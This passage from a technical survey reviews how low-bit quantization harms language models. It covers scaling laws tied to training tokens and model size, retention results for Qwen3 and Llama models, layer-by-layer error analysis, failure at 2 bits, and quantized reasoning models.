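Total-bits curves treat a model as finished and ignore how long its developers trained it. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, added training length as a variable. They used Pythia because its developers published checkpoints from throughout training. For each of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they took 20 checkpoints, the last after 206 billion tokens, and quantized them with GPTQ. With other methods and bit widths included, the study covers more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints. They measured damage as the rise in loss on ordinary web text, and fitted

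damage = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters without the embeddings, and P the bit width. D is in the numerator, so rounding does more damage to a model trained on more text. N and P are in the denominator, so more parameters and more bits both reduce the damage, and bits have a much larger effect. A damage of 0.2 means that the model gives the correct next token about 82% (e^−0.2) of the probability it did before rounding.

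Suppose a 1B model and a 12B model are each trained on 100 billion tokens, and both are quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ. The formula gives a damage of 0.22 for the 1B model and 0.13 for the 12B model, a 43% reduction. If the 12B model were instead trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, so that both models had 100 tokens per parameter, the formula would give it a damage of 0.47, about twice that of the 1B model. That is far more training data than anything in the fit. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so the 12B model had 75 times fewer tokens per parameter than the 160M model. This is why Ouyang and colleagues describe both large models and briefly trained models as undertrained.

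Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, arrived at a similar law independently by training their own models. These were much smaller, with 30 to 220 million parameters, and read 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. Some saw close to 1,000 tokens per parameter. The damage after GPTQ followed

damage = C × (D^0.507 / N^0.344) × e^(−P/0.59)

where C is a constant. The table gives the factor by which each law multiplies the damage after a given change.

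| Change | Ouyang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the training tokens | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Twice the parameters | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Eight times the parameters | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Twice the tokens and twice the parameters | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| 4 bits to 3 bits | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 3 bits to 2 bits | 9.3 | 5.4 |

The two laws agree almost exactly on the effect of training text but disagree about 2 bits. In the version by Kumar and colleagues, each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor, while in the other the factor grows as fewer bits remain. Both laws predict slightly less damage in larger models. To make up for going from 4 bits to 3, a model would need about 140 times as many parameters under one law and about 1,000 times as many under the other. These two numbers are not reliable as exact values, and Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants depend heavily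 on architecture and data. But that uncertainty is unlikely to explain why removing one bit has so much more effect than adding parameters.

Quantization damage grows with training while the full-precision loss falls ever more slowly, so past some point further training makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their smallest models at low precision. With their fitted constants, a model with eight times the parameters reaches this point after about twice as many tokens, and each extra bit of precision raises the number of tokens about fivefold. At 8 bits, reaching it would take implausibly many tokens.

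For models trained with rounded weights, they found a law of a different shape. Such a model behaves like a full-precision model with fewer weights, and its effective parameter count is

effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where γ measures how sensitive the weights are to rounding. The bracket depends on the bit width and not on N, so every size loses the same fraction of its weights, in effect. In their law the part of the loss due to limited size shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and the penalty for rounding shrinks with it. Four times the parameters halve the penalty, and the number of training tokens doesn't enter. If this is right, size protects a model trained with rounded weights better than it protects one rounded afterwards. The idea has lasted. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) still uses an effective parameter count to model what rounding the weights takes away.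 *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) likewise found that larger models tolerate lower bit widths, although there the match with full precision depended on token count too.

### Llama-2 and Llama-3 at 3 bits

Developers have trained models with about 7B parameters on more and more text. Ouyang and colleagues list 300 billion tokens for the 6.7B GPT-3 in 2020, 1 trillion for the first LLaMA-7B, 2 trillion for Llama-2-7B, and 15 trillion for Llama-3-8B in 2024. From this trend they expected models trained on 100 trillion tokens within a few years, and predicted that 2-bit and 3-bit quantization would damage them severely.

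The Pythia formula predicts a damage of 0.40 for Llama-3-8B at 4 bits, which would cut the probability of the correct token by a third. *An empirical study of LLaMA3 quantization* (2024) measured a decline of only about 2% at 4 bits, on perplexity and commonsense questions. Llama-3-8B was trained on more than seventy times as many tokens as any checkpoint in the fit, and the formula's constants evidently aren't accurate that far outside the fitted range. The form of the law may still hold, since Ouyang and colleagues also fitted it to Llama and Qwen models.

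A fairer test compares two models of similar size but very different training length. Zhou and colleagues did this at 3 bits, measuring retention with four rounding methods on 11 tests of commonsense, knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, retention (%) | Llama-3-8B, retention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 60.0 | 39.3 |
| GPTQ | 81.6 | 67.5 |
| AWQ | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| SPQR | 89.2 | 88.5 |

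With plain rounding and with GPTQ, the model with more training lost much more accuracy, as both laws predict. The gap with GPTQ was about 17 points on both the knowledge tests and the reasoning tests. With AWQ and SPQR, the two models were about equal. SPQR keeps higher precision for the weights that round worst, so it uses some extra memory.

The AWQ result is hard to reconcile with the training-data account. If long training packed so much information into the weights that 3 bits couldn't hold it, every rounding method should fail. But the result arises partly because AWQ does badly on Llama-2, where it trails GPTQ by nine points. When Ouyang and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiments with AWQ, both groups saw damage grow with training tokens. The two Llamas also differ in more than token count, including the mix of training text and the vocabulary. One pair of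 models can't settle the matter, but it shows that a bad result with GPTQ at 3 bits may be due more to GPTQ than to the model.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that earlier studies mistook the effect of the learning rate for the effect of training data. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and developers usually lower it towards the end of training. SmolLM3, a 3B model, was trained at a constant learning rate for most of its 11 trillion tokens. After an early rise, the damage from quantizing it to 4 bits stayed fairly level through trillions of tokens and rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall.

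They then trained a 160M model on budgets from 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. Rounding to 4 bits did about the same damage at every budget. With Kumar and colleagues' schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually from early on, damage grew with the token budget. With a constant rate and a late decline, it grew slowly in a 70M model and not at all in the 160M one. Larger learning rates also gave models that were equally good at full precision and were damaged less by rounding.

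Their explanation is that as the learning rate falls, training settles into a sharper valley of the loss, where a small change to the weights, such as rounding, raises the loss more. Ouyang and colleagues had similarly argued that late in training the weights change only in the third or fourth decimal place, so rounding pushes them outside the range they have recently occupied.

Kumar and colleagues had checked for this by switching to a linear decline in the learning rate, and the damage still grew with training, but they could do so only on their 30M model. Since the 70M model also showed some growth in damage under the newer schedule, training length may matter mainly for very small models with a great deal of text per parameter. The dispute is about the data term. Neither side has shown that the benefit of parameter count comes from the learning rate, and explaining that benefit in larger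 models will require experiments that examine their layers.

### From loss to accuracy

Both of the laws above predict loss, and Kumar and colleagues did no testing on downstream tasks. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, fitted accuracy instead. They quantized Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B with GPTQ, and divided 14 tests into recall of facts, application of knowledge, and reasoning. Leaving out the terms for group size and calibration text, their law is

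−ln(accuracy) = A × N^−a × (log₂ P)^−b

Accuracy here is scaled from 0 at chance level to 1 for a perfect score. The size exponent a was 0.315 for recall, 0.409 for application and 0.405 for reasoning, so reasoning gained about as much from size as application, a group that includes MMLU, and recall gained least. On Llama-3 models, recall was again lowest at 0.249, but application (0.447) was well ahead of reasoning (0.373). Reasoning stood out for its bit-width exponent b, which was 1.356 on Qwen3, compared with just under 1 for recall and application.

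These size exponents describe the quantized model's accuracy, so they combine the ordinary gain from size with any recovery. In this law, a given change in bit width multiplies −ln(accuracy) by the same factor at every size, with no term for larger models tolerating rounding better. Even so, larger models keep a larger share of their accuracy. Going from 8 bits to 3 multiplies −ln(accuracy) for reasoning by about 2.4, so accuracy becomes its 8-bit value to the power 2.4. A model at 30% falls to 6% and keeps about a fifth of its accuracy, while one at 80% falls to 59% and keeps about three-quarters.

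Larger models could therefore have better retention because they start out more accurate. That can't be the whole explanation, because StableLM-3B was so fragile despite being unusually good for its size. The law also doesn't hold at 2 bits. Zhou and colleagues left the 2-bit models out of the main fit, and when they fitted those of 4B and above separately, the formula explained hardly any of the variation in reasoning.

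### Reasoning models: where the next gigabyte should go

The total-bits question assumes that weights take up nearly all of the memory, which is not true for a reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2026) also counts the KV cache. The table shows part of its memory accounting for Qwen3 with a 16-bit cache.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits (GB) | Weights at 8 bits (GB) | Cache after 30,000 tokens (GB) |
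|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.26 | 1.93 | 3.20 |
| 4B | 2.49 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| 8B | 5.68 | 8.94 | 4.12 |
| 14B | 9.30 | 15.50 | 4.58 |
| 32B | 18.01 | 32.66 | 7.32 |

Cache size depends on how many layers and attention heads a model has, and these numbers grow much more slowly than its parameter count. For the 1.7B model at 4 bits, the cache for a long trace takes up two and a half times as much memory as the weights, but for the 32B model it takes up less than half as much as the weights.

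Kim and colleagues tested over 1,700 combinations of model size (0.6B to 32B), precision (4, 8 or 16 bits), trace length (2,000 to 30,000 tokens) and other settings. To control trace length, they inserted "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped early, and forced it to answer at the limit. They looked for the combinations that gave the highest accuracy for a given amount of total memory.

On AIME 2025, the best strategy changed at about 4.2 GB of weights, the size of the 4B model at 8 bits. Below that, it was better to use extra memory for a larger or more precise model than for longer traces. For example, the 4B model at 4 bits with 10,000 tokens beat the 1.7B model at 8 bits with 18,000, though both take about 3.9 GB for weights and cache combined. Above 4.2 GB, it was better to lengthen the traces until accuracy stopped improving. Running several traces in parallel and taking a majority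 vote also became worth the extra memory at about 4.2 GB.

This threshold concerns how to allocate memory. Reasoning doesn't appear at this size, models don't recover from quantization there, and accuracy doesn't jump. Kim and colleagues define a model's effective size as the memory its weights occupy, not its parameter count, so an 8B model at 4 bits (5.68 GB) is above the threshold and a 4B model at 4 bits is below it. The table shows that the 8-bit 4B model is also the point where the weights take up the same amount of memory as a 30,000-token cache, which is probably part of the reason for the switch.

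The location of the switch is approximate because the tests covered only six model sizes at three precisions. The nearest configurations on either side are the 1.7B model at 16 bits (3.78 GB) and the 8B model at 4 bits (5.68 GB). On the easier MATH-500, the switch came earlier, at around the 1.7B model at 16 bits. Kim and colleagues also use effective size to choose between shrinking the cache by deleting tokens and by rounding. They put that switch at an 8-bit 4B model in their summary but at an 8-bit 8B model in the detailed results.

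Their results also limit the 4-bit rule. On AIME, the 8B model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14B model at 4 bits, though the two models' weights take up nearly the same memory. The 32B model at 4 bits lost to both the 14B model at 8 bits and the 8B model at 16 bits, which are smaller files. Higher precision also beat larger size on code generation. On GPQA-Diamond, which they treat as a knowledge-intensive test, 4 bits was still the best use of memory at most budgets, much as Dettmers and Zettlemoyer had found on their short tests. Since they rounded no weights below 4 bits, the comparison doesn't show whether a 2-bit or 3-bit reasoning model could ever be the best use of memory.

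## Qwen3 at 0.6 to 14 billion parameters: why larger models lose less

Scaling laws describe how much a quantized model loses, but not where in the model the loss arises. Zhou and colleagues studied both in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, the paper that defines retention. They used GPTQ to quantize five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. They measured retention on a set of ordinary tests, then compared the quantized and full-precision models layer by layer.

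The full study, which also covers Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, uses 11 tests, and the comparison of Qwen3 sizes uses nine of them. The commonsense tests are WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy (simple science questions), the knowledge tests are TriviaQA and MMLU, and the reasoning tests are GSM8K, MathQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge (harder science questions). Zhou and colleagues averaged retention within each group and then across the three groups with equal weight. The table gives the results in percent.

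| Bits | Tests | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | All | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | All | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 3 | Commonsense | 55.3 | 70.2 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 93.7 |
| 3 | Knowledge | 15.5 | 39.0 | 66.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 |
| 3 | Reasoning | 20.9 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| 2 | All | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

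Quantizing to 8 bits did not reduce above-chance accuracy at any size. At 4 bits, the two smallest models lost 19% and 29% of it, while the models from 4B up lost less than 5%. The sizes differed most at 3 bits, where the 0.6B model kept less than a third and the 14B model kept seven-eighths.

At 3 bits, reasoning and knowledge recover by almost the same amount. Between 0.6B and 14B, retention rises by 65.5 points on reasoning and 68.1 on knowledge. It rises by only 38.4 points on commonsense because the smallest model already retains more than half. The groups are closer in the share of the loss that disappears: 86% for commonsense, 81% for knowledge and 83% for reasoning. These results, which leave out the ordinary gain from size, do not support the 2023 LLaMA study's claim that reasoning gains most from scale.

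Knowledge retention rises with each increase in model size, but reasoning retention hardly changes between 0.6B and 1.7B and then jumps from 23.5% to 65.7% at 4B. As with LLaMA, one model per size is too few to show a threshold, and the jump may come from any of the four tests in the reasoning group.

The four "reasoning" tests are quite different tasks. Only GSM8K requires the model to write out its working and produce the answer itself. The model picks from five options on MathQA, four on ARC-Challenge and two on StrategyQA. GSM8K counts for a quarter of the group, and none of the tests requires the long traces that reasoning models write.

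Retention is unreliable when a model scores close to chance. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the same family. In that study, full-precision Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.2% on WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, and the 4-bit GPTQ version scored 53.4%. The drop is about 35 questions out of 1,267, but it removes 45% of the model's above-chance accuracy. Some of the 29% loss at 0.6B may also come from small drops in near-chance scores.

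The trend is steadier on MMLU because the models score further above chance. Based on the scores Zheng and colleagues report, the 4-bit GPTQ models kept 86% of their above-chance accuracy at 0.6B, 88% at 1.7B, 95% at 4B, 97% at 8B, 98% at 14B and 99% at 32B. The raw drop also shrank, from 3.1 points at 0.6B to 0.6 points at 32B, so the trend doesn't depend on dividing by a small number.

Zhou and colleagues give slightly different values for the 8B and 14B models in a table comparing rounding methods. There the 3-bit GPTQ models keep 83.3% and 90.8% overall, against 81.2% and 87.9% in the size comparison. The two missing commonsense tests can explain part of the gap, but knowledge and reasoning use the same tests in both tables and still differ by 1.6 to 4.0 points. Differences no larger than that between neighbouring models, such as 95.4% against 95.9% at 4 bits, therefore mean little.

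In the table, having five to seven times as many parameters roughly makes up for dropping from 4 bits to 3. The 4B model at 3 bits keeps about the same share of its accuracy as the 0.6B model at 4 bits (72.4% and 70.8%), and the 8B model at 3 bits keeps about the same share as the 1.7B model at 4 bits (81.2% and 80.7%). The scaling laws fitted to loss put the factor at 140 or more. But more accurate models keep a larger share of their accuracy anyway, so the smaller factor may overstate how well size protects a model.

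Increasing model size helps less when the rounding method is better. Going from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B at 3 bits raised retention by 26.1 points with plain rounding, 7.5 with GPTQ, 4.4 with AWQ and 3.3 with SPQR. Going from Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B raised it by 15.7, 5.7, 10.9 and 2.4 points with the same methods, in the same order. The larger model lost less in all eight comparisons, but the gain with SPQR is barely bigger than the discrepancy between the two tables.

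### Signal and noise inside a model

Unlike test scores, the internal measurements don't depend on how good the model was before rounding, so they can distinguish a model that rounding disturbs less from one that simply had more accuracy to spare.

Each layer of a language model takes in a vector for every token, the hidden state, and passes on an updated one. The vector has a thousand or more entries, called channels. Zhou and colleagues ran the full-precision and quantized versions of a model on the same text and treated the full-precision hidden state as the signal and the difference between the two versions as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is then

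SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal energy / noise energy)

where energy means the sum of squared values. The unit is the decibel (dB). At 10 dB the signal has ten times the energy of the noise, and at 20 dB a hundred times.

To test whether this ratio is related to test scores, they compared pairs of settings that differed in only one respect, such as model size. A pair counted as agreeing if the setting with the higher SNR also had the higher retention. They dropped pairs whose retention differed by less than a point. If SNR and retention were unrelated, half of the pairs would agree.

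Pairs that differed in bit width agreed 98.3% of the time, and pairs that differed in rounding method agreed 86.8% to 89.4% of the time. For pairs that differed in size, agreement depended on how Zhou and colleagues reduced thousands of channels to one number. With a typical channel (the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile within each layer, then the median across layers), 87.7% to 89.2% of pairs agreed. With the 99th percentile, which picks out the cleanest channels, 67.7% agreed. With global energy, which sums signal and noise over all channels and layers before dividing, only 47.7% agreed, no better than chance. A few channels with very large values can dominate those sums.

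An agreement of 88% is respectable, but it isn't a strong test, because the percentages come from 65 pairs that aren't independent: the same models appear in many of them. Parameter count does at least as well at 3 bits, where it orders every pair of sizes correctly, both overall and in each of the three groups. The SNR is more useful for explaining the losses than for predicting them.

### Three sources of error in one layer

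Noise enters wherever the model multiplies by a rounded matrix. Take one row of such a matrix, the weights w that produce one output channel. Rounding turns w into w + δ. For an input x, the correct output is w·x and the error is δ·x. Zhou and colleagues fed each matrix the clean inputs from the full-precision model, so that only its own rounding contributed, and split the resulting ratio into three terms:

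SNR = M + S − N

- M = 10 × log₁₀(|w|² / |δ|²) compares the size of the weights with the size of their rounding error.
- S measures how much of the input's energy lies along the direction of w, and so how strongly the input drives the correct output.
- N measures how much of the input's energy lies along the direction of δ, and so how strongly the input brings out the error.

In a made-up example, the rounding error has 4% of the energy of the weights, which is what Sukthanker and Cameron calculated for ideal 3-bit rounding. Then M is 10 × log₁₀(25), or 14 dB. If half of the input's energy lies along w, S is −3 dB, and if 5% lies along δ, N is −13 dB. The SNR is 14 − 3 + 13 = 24 dB. If a different kind of text raises the share along δ to 20% while the weights and S stay the same, N rises to −7 dB and the SNR falls to 18 dB. The error in the output then has four times as much energy.

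Lowering the bit width from 8 to 2 steadily reduces M, changes N only slightly and leaves S unchanged, because S depends only on the original weights and the text. Rounding methods differ in both M and N. At 3 bits, SPQR does well on both, and plain rounding does badly. AWQ keeps the weight error smaller than GPTQ does, but more of that error affects the output when the model processes the text.

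The kind of text changes only S and N. Zhou and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and GSM8K had the lowest SNR, mainly because its N was the highest. Mathematical text has more of its energy in the directions that rounding has damaged, possibly because GPTQ's generic calibration text doesn't exercise the directions that arithmetic needs. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest calibrating on task-specific text, though they didn't test it. Their GSM8K inputs consisted of worked examples, a question and a cue to answer, so the low SNR applies to text the model reads and doesn't measure how errors accumulate over steps the model writes itself.

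Model size changes all three terms. As the 3-bit Qwen3 models grow, M rises up to the middle sizes and then dips a little, so the relative weight error shrinks at first and then stops improving. S tends to fall with size, which lowers the SNR, but N also tends to fall, which raises it. Part of both declines probably comes from width alone. Zhou and colleagues scale the input so that its total energy is 1, so in a layer with twice as many inputs, each direction gets half as much energy on average. This lowers S and N by 3 dB each, and the two changes cancel in the SNR. Overall, larger models have a higher SNR, though not at every step, and no single term accounts for the increase.

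### How errors grow from layer to layer

A layer in the middle of a model receives a hidden state that earlier layers have already disturbed. To follow the build-up, Zhou and colleagues turned the ratio upside down. R(l) is the noise energy entering layer l divided by the signal energy, so a larger R means more damage. They then wrote

R(l+1) = G(l) × R(l) + Q(l)

Q(l) is the new error from rounding layer l, measured with clean inputs. G(l) is the gain, measured by passing the disturbed hidden state through the full-precision version of the layer. The layer magnifies incoming error if G is above 1 and shrinks it if G is below 1.

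Small differences in G matter a great deal because they multiply. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that every layer has the same gain and adds the same new error, Q = 0.002.

| Layers passed | R with G = 1.1 | R with G = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.115 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 0.329 | 0.045 |

After 30 layers, the noise has a third of the signal's energy in the model with G = 1.1 (an SNR of 4.8 dB) and less than a twentieth in the model with G = 0.98 (13.4 dB). To match the second model, the first would need rounding errors with a seventh of the energy in every layer. The gap comes from the early layers, because their errors pass through many later ones. The first layer's error passes through 29 more, which multiply its energy by 1.1²⁹, or about 16, in the first model and by 0.98²⁹, or about 0.56, in the second.

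The actual gains vary from layer to layer, but the 3-bit Qwen3 models roughly follow this pattern. In the middle layers, the small models, most clearly 0.6B and 1.7B, magnify the error over a long stretch of layers. The larger models pass it on roughly unchanged or shrink it slightly, apart from a few isolated layers with high gains. Larger models also add less new error in most layers. Inherited error makes up most of the total in the early, middle and late thirds of every model, so the gains apply to most of the error. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on Wikipedia text, HellaSwag and GSM8K. 3-bit retention also improves most between 1.7B and 4B, as expected if magnification in the middle layers were the cause, but five models are too few to establish that.

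The recurrence leaves out a term for how old and new errors overlap. To test whether this omission matters, Zhou and colleagues ran the recurrence from zero error with the measured G and Q. On a logarithmic scale, the result accounted for 98% of the variation in observed error on HellaSwag and 92% on GSM8K, though it was visibly off in places for the 8B model on GSM8K. Because G and Q come from the same models, this agreement supports the recurrence as a description of how error builds up in them, but it doesn't predict the error of a new model.

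The gains may be unreliable because Zhou and colleagues calculated them from total energy in each layer, and total energy over the whole model failed to rank models by size. They also tracked the median channel, which doesn't have this weakness, and there too the larger models carried less error through most layers. However, the median-channel results only cover the accumulated error and the new error, so they aren't evidence about the gain itself.

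### Evidence from changing the errors directly

Larger models have smaller errors and better retention in these measurements, but the measurements don't establish that the smaller errors cause the better retention. Zhou and colleagues leave that question to future work. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering it, mainly with Qwen3-32B and a 4-bit number format that needs no calibration text.

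They first compared the trained model with an untrained copy whose weights were random. Rounding changed both sets of weights by almost the same relative amount, but the relative error in the final hidden state was 6.7 times larger in the untrained copy. They traced the difference to cancellation that the model acquires in training, where the error a layer adds tends to point against the error it inherits from earlier layers.

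To test whether the cancellation matters, they changed the direction of the new error in layers 17 to 48 of the 64-layer model. When they kept each layer's new error the same size but turned it at right angles to the inherited error, nothing cancelled and the final relative error grew by a factor of 2.94. Since R is a ratio of squares, R grew by a factor of about 8.6. When they instead reversed the new error wherever it had been cancelling, the final relative error grew by a factor of 8.41.

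Chen and colleagues also found that nearly all of the cancellation (99.9%) comes from the way a layer responds to a disturbed input, rather than from the rounding of its own weights. In the recurrence, this response is part of G, so a trained layer that corrects part of its input error has a lower gain. The result also suggests that the overlap Zhou and colleagues left out is small, at least at 4 bits in a 32B model. The evidence that cancellation gets stronger with size still comes from the comparison of five Qwen3 models, not from this experiment.

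Rounding error in the final hidden state can change an answer only through the output head, which compares that state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. In Qwen3-32B, rounding rotated the hidden state by about 12.5 degrees but changed its angle to the average token's vector by only 0.16 degrees, because in a space with thousands of dimensions most rotations barely change the angle to any given vector. In the formula that Chen and colleagues derive, this reduction grows with the square root of the model's width, so quadrupling the width raises it from about 45-fold to 90-fold. That might be another reason why larger models lose less. But the relative change in a token's score also depends on how closely the hidden state already matched that token, so width alone doesn't determine it.

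Chen and colleagues' text comparisons partly fit the finding that GSM8K has the lowest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The 4-bit model's loss rose by 3.3% on GSM8K text, 1.5% on Wikipedia, and 0.7% on general web text. However, quantization changed the most likely next token less often on GSM8K (8.3% of positions) than on Wikipedia (12.7%) or web text (10.7%). They studied one token at a time and did not determine what happens over a long answer.

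The evidence about size has other limits. The Qwen3 comparison stops at 14B and covers only post-training quantization of weights. The five models may also differ in training settings such as the learning rate, which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues linked to the damage from rounding. Zhou and colleagues measured the gains only at 3 bits, where size makes the most difference.

### Two bits: no recovery up to 14B

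At 2 bits, larger models no longer have an advantage. The 0.6B model kept 6.3% of its above-chance accuracy, the 8B model 2.2% and the 14B model 8.4%. Larger models can be quantized about one bit further before their accuracy collapses, but it still collapses, at least with GPTQ. Zheng and colleagues extend the comparison to 32B, using GPTQ with one scale for every 128 weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

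| Test and precision | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 16-bit | 47.1 | 60.0 | 69.7 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 81.2 |
| MMLU, 2-bit | 23.5 | 25.6 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| HellaSwag, 16-bit | 37.6 | 46.0 | 52.2 | 57.1 | 60.9 | 63.9 |
| HellaSwag, 2-bit | 25.6 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 30.3 | 36.0 | 38.6 |

The 2-bit models score at chance (25%) on MMLU up to 8B and only three points above it at 14B and 32B. Retention on HellaSwag rises from 5% at 0.6B to 31% at 14B and 35% at 32B, so the ability to choose a plausible end to a sentence seems to recover before knowledge does. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from about 24,000 at 0.6B to 25.5 at 14B, then rose to 38.4 at 32B. LLaMA showed a similar pattern, with the 2-bit 65B model worse than the 30B.

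GPTQ's settings matter more at 2 bits than at any other precision. In their scaling-law study, Zhou and colleagues varied the group size (the number of weights that share a scale) from 32 to 1,024 and the amount of calibration text from 8 to 1,024 samples. No setting helped models below 2B. From 4B up, recall of facts and application of knowledge recovered with small groups and plentiful calibration text, but reasoning did not improve under any setting.

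In their fits, −ln(accuracy) for recall at 2 bits changes with group size to the power of about 0.60, while the usual exponent is about 0.07. A model that scores 10% on the 0-to-1 scale with groups of 128 would score about 37% with groups of 32, compared with 12% under the usual exponent. But the smaller groups need more scales, which raise the memory use of these "2-bit" weights to at least 2.5 bits each.

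The failure also seems partly due to GPTQ. Zheng and colleagues tested BiLLM, a post-training method that stores most weights in a single bit, and its MMLU retention rose from 16% at 8B to 28% at 14B and 58% at 32B. Those results need checking, because BiLLM's HellaSwag score at 32B is higher than the full-precision model's, which is hard to believe. Methods that train the rounded weights recover far more, even in small models.

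*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines why 2-bit quantization is so different from 4-bit. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and facts that the full-precision model completes correctly, such as the capital of a country. With GPTQ at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B got 27% of these facts wrong and Qwen3-8B got 12% wrong, but the right answer usually stayed among the top few candidates. At 2 bits, the right answer typically ranked in the thousands, and the model produced common words such as "the" instead.

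They then copied hidden states from the full-precision model into the quantized one. In the 4-bit model, replacing the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name in an early layer often restored the answer, so the later layers still worked when given a cleaner input. In the 2-bit model the same replacement did nothing, because the later layers couldn't use even a correct input.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues rounded only the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits and left the rest at full precision. On facts that the 4-bit model still got right, accuracy fell from 100% to 65% with one rounded layer, 42% with two, and 2.5% with six. The 26 full-precision layers that followed did not correct the errors. The recurrence describes errors small enough for a layer to pass on or shrink, so a low gain in later layers doesn't help when the first few have already destroyed the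 signal.

At 2 bits, more than 30% of the values that switch feed-forward neurons on or off had the wrong sign, and only about a tenth of the most active neurons were the same as in the full-precision model. The 2-bit error also lay largely along the signal's main directions (a similarity of about 0.8, compared with 0.3 at 4 bits), so it overwrote information instead of blurring it.

Keeping the first two layers of the 4-bit Llama at 8 bits restored 68% of the facts it had lost, and boosting the output of its most confident layer raised this to 75%. Neither repair helped the 2-bit model, nor did EoRA, a method that adds small correction matrices without training. Zhou and colleagues concluded that such a model needs retraining, which is consistent with the gains from LoRA training in the 2-bit 65B LLaMA. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on recall, so their results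 don't show whether the layers of a much larger model would still work after 2-bit rounding, or whether reasoning breaks down in the same way.

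## Reasoning models at three and four bits

Few tests in the Qwen3 comparisons require long reasoning traces, where rounding errors could accumulate and extra parameters might protect a model less. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu et al., 2025) measured how much quantization harms reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Most of these models descend from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek used distillation, training smaller models on 800,000 samples of R1's output, starting from Qwen models of 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B and LLaMA models of 8B and 70B. The study also included QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained by reinforcement learning, a method that reinforces a model's successful attempts at problems.

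The five tests were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Liu and colleagues rounded the weights with GPTQ and AWQ in groups of 128 and cut off traces at 32,768 tokens.

### The average loss at each size

The table gives the distilled Qwen models' average accuracy over the five tests at 16 bits, and the change in percentage points after quantization.

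| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit accuracy (%) | 48.7 | 63.3 | 71.9 | 74.5 |
| 4-bit AWQ | −1.4 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | −2.1 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| 3-bit AWQ | −16.6 | −6.8 | −5.3 | −3.2 |
| 3-bit GPTQ | −10.7 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −4.8 |

At 4 bits, every model stayed within about two points of its 16-bit score, and size made no visible difference. At 3 bits, with the better method at each size, the loss shrank from 10.7 points at 1.5B to 4.5 at 7B and 2.8 at 14B. It was 3.2 points at 32B, so the gain from size stopped somewhere after 14B. Calculated from the average scores, the 3-bit models kept 76%, 92%, 96% and 95% of their 16-bit scores, from smallest to largest.

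It is hard to tell whether the gain ends there. The loss kept shrinking up to 32B with AWQ but grew again with GPTQ, mostly because the 32B model fell from 54.9% to 41.0% on LiveCodeBench. The scores are also noisy. They all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests a single answer per problem. By a rough calculation, the sampling error of a five-test average is about 1.3 points. The 32B model solved 74 AIME problems at 16 bits, 64 with GPTQ at 4 bits and 69 with GPTQ at 3 bits, though removing a bit is unlikely to have helped. Red Hat (2025), which released quantized versions of the same distilled models, sampled 20 answers per question because scores on small tests vary so much.

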